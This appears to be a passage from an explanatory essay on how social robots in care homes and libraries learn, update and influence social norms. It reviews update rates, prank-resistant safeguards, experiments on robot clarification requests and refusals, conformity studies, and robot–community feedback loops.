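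*A/IS culture and context* advises the system or its designer to consult users and community representatives before adding a norm or changing its priority. It also recommends that the system document how it resolves conflicts and share that record with users, the community and outside evaluators. The representatives could be elected officials or randomly chosen members of the community. Random choice would help a care home avoid a panel of only the most outspoken relatives. The guidance calls for democratic procedures to handle clashes between local norms and wider principles, but these procedures don't exist yet.

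A home could put much of this into practice by recording who proposed each norm, whom the home consulted, who objected and which manager approved it. The manager should be accountable for including the norm, and the manufacturer for whether the robot follows it. Otherwise, each can blame the other when the robot makes a mistake, such as opening the wrong door.

Residents also need a way to appeal. A committee that meets once a month is too slow for someone whose door the robot opened last night, so her objection should stop the hourly checks at once, and the committee can decide later whether to restart them. But a safety norm that protects other people, such as the robot's rule against entering other people's rooms, should stay in force while a resident's objection is reviewed. Some residents with dementia won't be able to complain, so they need an advocate to watch how they react to the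 robot, and it shouldn't be the son who asked for the checks.

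## What happens when norms change, or when robots change them?

A norm base goes out of date even if everyone in the building has approved it. People often drop a norm without announcing it, and a robot that still follows it begins to look odd or rude. Eriksson and colleagues report in a worldwide survey that everyday norms have become more permissive over time, so a robot with old entries may well be too strict.

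A robot can also be out of date on its first day if designers train it on old material. Coggins and Steinert mention systems that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain ideas about parenting that few parents still hold.

### A violation or a new norm?

Coggins and Steinert give two examples of norms that people abandoned. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks. Formal office dress declined more slowly, over about twenty years. The first people to wear casual clothes to work were breaking a norm, and it became clear only later that they had been early in abandoning it. Sociologists call such people *norm entrepreneurs* if their example signals to others that they can ignore the norm too. Coggins and Steinert suggest that Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg had this effect on office dress.

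When someone breaks a norm, a robot can't tell whether they are a norm entrepreneur or an ordinary rule-breaker, because that depends on whether other people later follow. Most violations don't start a new norm, so Coggins and Steinert consider it safer to treat each one as ordinary rule-breaking at first.

Other people's reactions to a violation can help show whether a norm is changing. If colleagues stare at a man in jeans, they still demand formal dress, but if nobody seems to mind, the norm may be weakening. A robot that records compliance and demand separately could therefore notice when people have stopped both following a norm and insisting on it. However, people often tolerate violations in silence, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the norm has changed.

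The handshake was easier in one respect, because health authorities told people to stop. A robot that learned only by watching might have kept offering its hand, and in a building closed by lockdown it would have seen no greetings to learn from. A manager could have switched the norm off in a minute. Suspending the norm would have been better than deleting it, because many people have since gone back to shaking hands.

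### How fast should a robot change its mind?

In the update rule that Sarathy and colleagues use, p1 is the weight given to the robot's existing belief. If a robot starts out certain of a norm, each contrary observation multiplies its belief by p1. With p1 = 0.8, the belief falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, dropping below one half at the fourth observation. With p1 = 0.98, this takes 35 observations.

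| p1 | Observations until belief is below one half, if everyone has dropped the norm | The same, on average, if 40% still follow it | Weight of the last ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 35 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 35 | 89 | 18% |

A few people can mislead the fast learner. Suppose one library reader in ten usually talks, so the robot's belief in the norm of silence is about 0.9. Three talkative friends arriving together would lower it to 0.46. The robot might then start talking to readers itself, although the norm has not changed. The slow learner would hardly react to the three friends, but it would keep telling people to be quiet long after most of them had stopped caring about silence.

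The delay in calendar time depends on how often the situation comes up. A robot at a reception desk might see 35 greetings in a morning. A norm about funerals might apply twice a month, so 35 observations would take almost a year and a half.

The robot can't tell from the uncertainty interval that a norm may be changing, because contrary evidence never widens the interval. A designer could store two beliefs for each norm, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. After five contrary observations in a row, the fast belief (p1 = 0.8) would be 0.33 and the slow one (p1 = 0.98) would be 0.90. When the gap is that large, the robot should conclude that either the norm or the people in the room have changed, and ask someone.

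A designer can have a robot update different norms at different speeds, because the algorithm sets p1 anew for each norm and each observation. The robot could quickly learn a new greeting but be slow to give up a norm against entering bedrooms, since wrongly dropping that norm does real harm and using an outdated greeting only embarrasses people.

### Pranks and safeguards

Anyone who knows that a robot learns from people's behavior can deliberately teach it something false. Four students could do this to a library robot with p1 = 0.8 by taking turns shouting near it, and one student could do it by shouting four times if the robot counts each shout as a new source. *Agency and Influence*, Jackson's (2022) doctoral thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, warns designers not to assume that people act sensibly and in good faith, since even children have abused robots out of curiosity.

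Counting each person only once would stop the lone prankster. But the robot would then have to recognise people and remember what each did, and many library users would object to that more than to the shouting.

Weighting sources avoids some of this surveillance, because the robot needs to know only what kind of person it is watching. If a librarian's conduct has a weight of 0.4 and a child's has 0.05, a robot that starts out certain of a norm will drop below one-half belief after two violations by the librarian, but only after 14 by children. This makes pranks harder but gives staff more power over the norms. In a care home, residents might want to end a norm that suits the staff, but the residents' conduct would count least.

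Asking before changing a norm is a better safeguard, as long as the robot asks someone other than the person who just broke it. Robots could also help each other by comparing their uncertainty intervals, as Sarathy and colleagues propose. If robots in five branch libraries have learned a norm of silence and a sixth hasn't, either pranksters have misled the sixth or its branch has a different custom, and someone still has to find out which.

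Some norms fade without any event that would prompt the robot to ask about them, and expiry dates can catch these. A home that reviews each of its forty norms yearly would average less than one review a week. When a norm expires, the robot should ask about it and keep following it until it gets an answer. If prohibitions lapsed automatically, the robot could start entering bedrooms because nobody had renewed the rule against it.

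A person can also review each change before it takes effect. The robot should show the reviewer how many different people broke the norm, over how many days, and whether anyone objected. A reviewer may stop reading if the list is long, so the robot should submit only changes that matter.

Users shouldn't be able to change certain norms, such as those on handing out medicine or sharing recordings. But these norms still need someone responsible for revising them. A permanent rule to lean close to residents who are hard of hearing, for example, would have become dangerous during the pandemic.

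### New norms around robots

Robots can also affect the norms they are supposed to follow. Coggins and Steinert warn that besides adding to pluralistic ignorance, a robot can slow a change the community wants, because dissenters see it follow the old norm and conclude they are alone.

Other norms may arise because people have to work around what a robot can't do. In Coggins and Steinert's example, a hospital robot has a nurse's manner but can't give medicine or handle an emergency. Nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long, and patients would have to learn which requests need a human. Reminding forgetful patients of this could take nurses more time than the robot saves. Coggins and Steinert also cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle's worry that lonely people will come to accept a machine's company as good enough care.

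These are predictions, and the closest data are about voice assistants. Coggins and Steinert cite reports that regular users pick up a commanding way of speaking, and a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants. But someone who is rude to a voice assistant may still be polite to other people, so the survey doesn't show that the habit carries over.

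Jackson suggests that robots might change norms without speaking. If all self-driving cars kept the same distance from the car in front, human drivers might start to do so too. This is also a conjecture, though researchers could test it by measuring the distances drivers keep.

### Can a robot's question weaken a norm?

The evidence about robots that talk is more direct. Dialogue systems often ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguous word, before other software has checked whether the order is acceptable. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" and there are two students in the room. The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" It would refuse either order, but the question makes it sound willing to punch one of them, because listeners normally expect a speaker to ask only for information the speaker needs. If the person picks Alice and the robot refuses, people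 may still wonder whether it would punch Bob.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether such a question also changes people's own view of the norm. They used data from 58 Americans recruited online. Participants first watched a video in which the robot Pepper mentioned that an experiment had been running all night on a laboratory computer. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible), and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

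Next, 29 participants saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other 29 saw the person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both cases, Pepper asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. All the participants then answered the same two questions again.

Participants at first rated the action as clearly wrong, averaging about 2. Their ratings rose more if they had seen the exchange about knocking over a computer. The difference between the groups was large, at about one standard deviation (95% credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6), and was similar for participants' own views and the views they attributed to the robot.

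Jackson's thesis also reports an earlier experiment that found the same pattern with written descriptions. In that experiment, 60 people imagined telling a robot to inspect or destroy a computer.

Both experiments have a serious weakness, because the groups heard different orders as well as different questions. The person in the video seemed reasonable, so participants may have decided that the computer was already broken, or that she had some other good reason for the order. Jackson acknowledges that the order itself could have raised the ratings. Asking participants for a rating after the order but before the robot's question would have separated the two effects.

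### Checking an order before asking about it

Jackson and Williams proposed a repair in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020). The robot considers every possible meaning of an ambiguous order and simulates carrying it out in a copy of its model of the world. It sets aside any meaning that would involve a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible. What it does next depends on how many meanings remain:

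- If several remain, it asks which of these the speaker meant.
- If one remains, it states that it is assuming this meaning and starts the task.
- If none remain, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

For example, a robot may know of two vases, a plastic one and a fragile one that it isn't allowed to fetch. When someone asks for "the vase", it announces that it will get the plastic one. If someone orders it to destroy the vase, it refuses, whichever vase they meant. This works less well for an order like "take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or list.

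Jackson tested the repair with 80 people, who watched a video in which an office worker, alone with Pepper, tells it to steal "the cash box". In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green or the red box. In the other, it refuses to steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, Pepper as more intelligent, and its reply as more appropriate.

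The table gives the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the groups differ as if they don't. A large Bayes factor doesn't necessarily mean that the difference is large.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Participants' own view of the act | The view they attributed to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 60 people | The order (inspect or destroy), with a matching question | 107 | 9,398 |
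| Video, 58 people | The order (inspect or knock over), with a matching question | 310 | 331 |
| Repair, 80 people | The robot's reply (question or refusal) to the same order | 19 | 12,924 |

In the last experiment everyone heard the same order, so the order can't explain the difference between groups, as it could in the other experiments. The robot's reply does seem to affect people's own views, though the evidence is much weaker here. Jackson also used a one-tailed test, which roughly doubles the Bayes factor when the result goes in the predicted direction. Because there was no neutral comparison, we can't tell whether the robot's question weakened the norm against stealing or its refusal strengthened it. A third group that saw the order but no reply would have helped to separate the two.

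The videos also end before Pepper would have refused to steal the box the worker chose. Jackson expects a later refusal would shrink the difference but not remove it. Participants gave immediate ratings about a stranger's robot, and nobody measured what they did afterwards. Jackson says it is an open question whether the effect lasts and whether it changes behaviour.

The result still needs an independent replication. Hanson and colleagues cite it as a reason for robots to state the norm when they refuse, but their own experiment measured which refusals people prefer, and the 200-person replication by Mott and colleagues also concerned the style of a refusal. The repair is still sensible, because a robot shouldn't offer a choice between two things it won't do. But it depends on an up-to-date norm base, since a robot that confidently cites an outdated norm when it refuses may help preserve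 that norm.

### Do people follow a robot's lead?

Other experiments on whether people conform to robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises several that build on Solomon Asch's studies, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone before them had. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, but Salomons and colleagues did, using a different version of the task. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. A library might therefore have more reason to worry about the example a robot sets in the children's section than in the reading room.

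Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), studied influence after a much longer acquaintance. For three months, 62 American military cadets did command exercises with an assistant, a Furhat robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million).

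After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answers towards that option, whether their assistant was a robot or a human. The assistant then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and most of those who had changed their answers did so again, often returning to their first choice.

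A robot can apparently shift people's judgments about as much as a human adviser can, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. All the cadets received advice, so some may have changed their answers just because they were asked to think again. The reversal suggests that the advice hadn't given them a lasting new norm. But a robot in a care home might repeat the same message every day with nobody to contradict it, and we can't tell from this study what effect that would have.

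### When a robot learns from conduct it has shaped

None of these experiments let the robot learn from the people it had influenced, so a feedback loop between robot and community is a conjecture. Simple arithmetic shows how one could work, however.

Suppose 30 of every 100 library visitors would keep quiet without being asked. The robot believes in a norm of silence, so it asks the other 70 to be quiet, and half of them comply. The robot observes 65 quiet visitors out of 100. Its belief settles at around 0.65, which is above one half, so it keeps asking. If it had never asked, its belief would have settled at around 0.30 and it would have dropped the norm.

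Two otherwise identical robots in identical libraries could therefore end up with opposite norms if only one started out assuming that visitors should be quiet. Each would have plenty of evidence for its norm, but neither robot's records would show that most visitors in both libraries would rather talk.

How long this lasts depends on how fast the robot learns. With p1 = 0.98, the belief would stay close to 0.65, and the robot could enforce the outdated norm for years. With p1 = 0.8, a few talkative visitors in a row would sometimes push the belief below one half. The robot would then stop asking and learn that most people talk, though a run of quiet visitors could later restart the loop.

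The loop also requires the robot to have considerable influence. If only one in five of the 70 complied, the robot would see 44 quiet visitors and drop the norm. In this example, more than two in seven have to comply for the robot to keep the norm. The mixed results on conformity don't show whether real robots have that much influence, and the amount probably differs between a robot that asks people to be quiet and one that is just quiet itself.

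A designer can weaken the loop by having the robot count only what people do before it speaks to them. In the example, it would record 30 quiet visitors instead of 65. This doesn't work for regulars, who may be quiet because they expect a reminder. To account for them, a library could switch off the reminders for a few weeks or compare its visitors with those at a similar branch that has no robot. A care home could hardly suspend its rule about closed bedroom doors as a test, so it would have to ask the residents whether they still want the rule.
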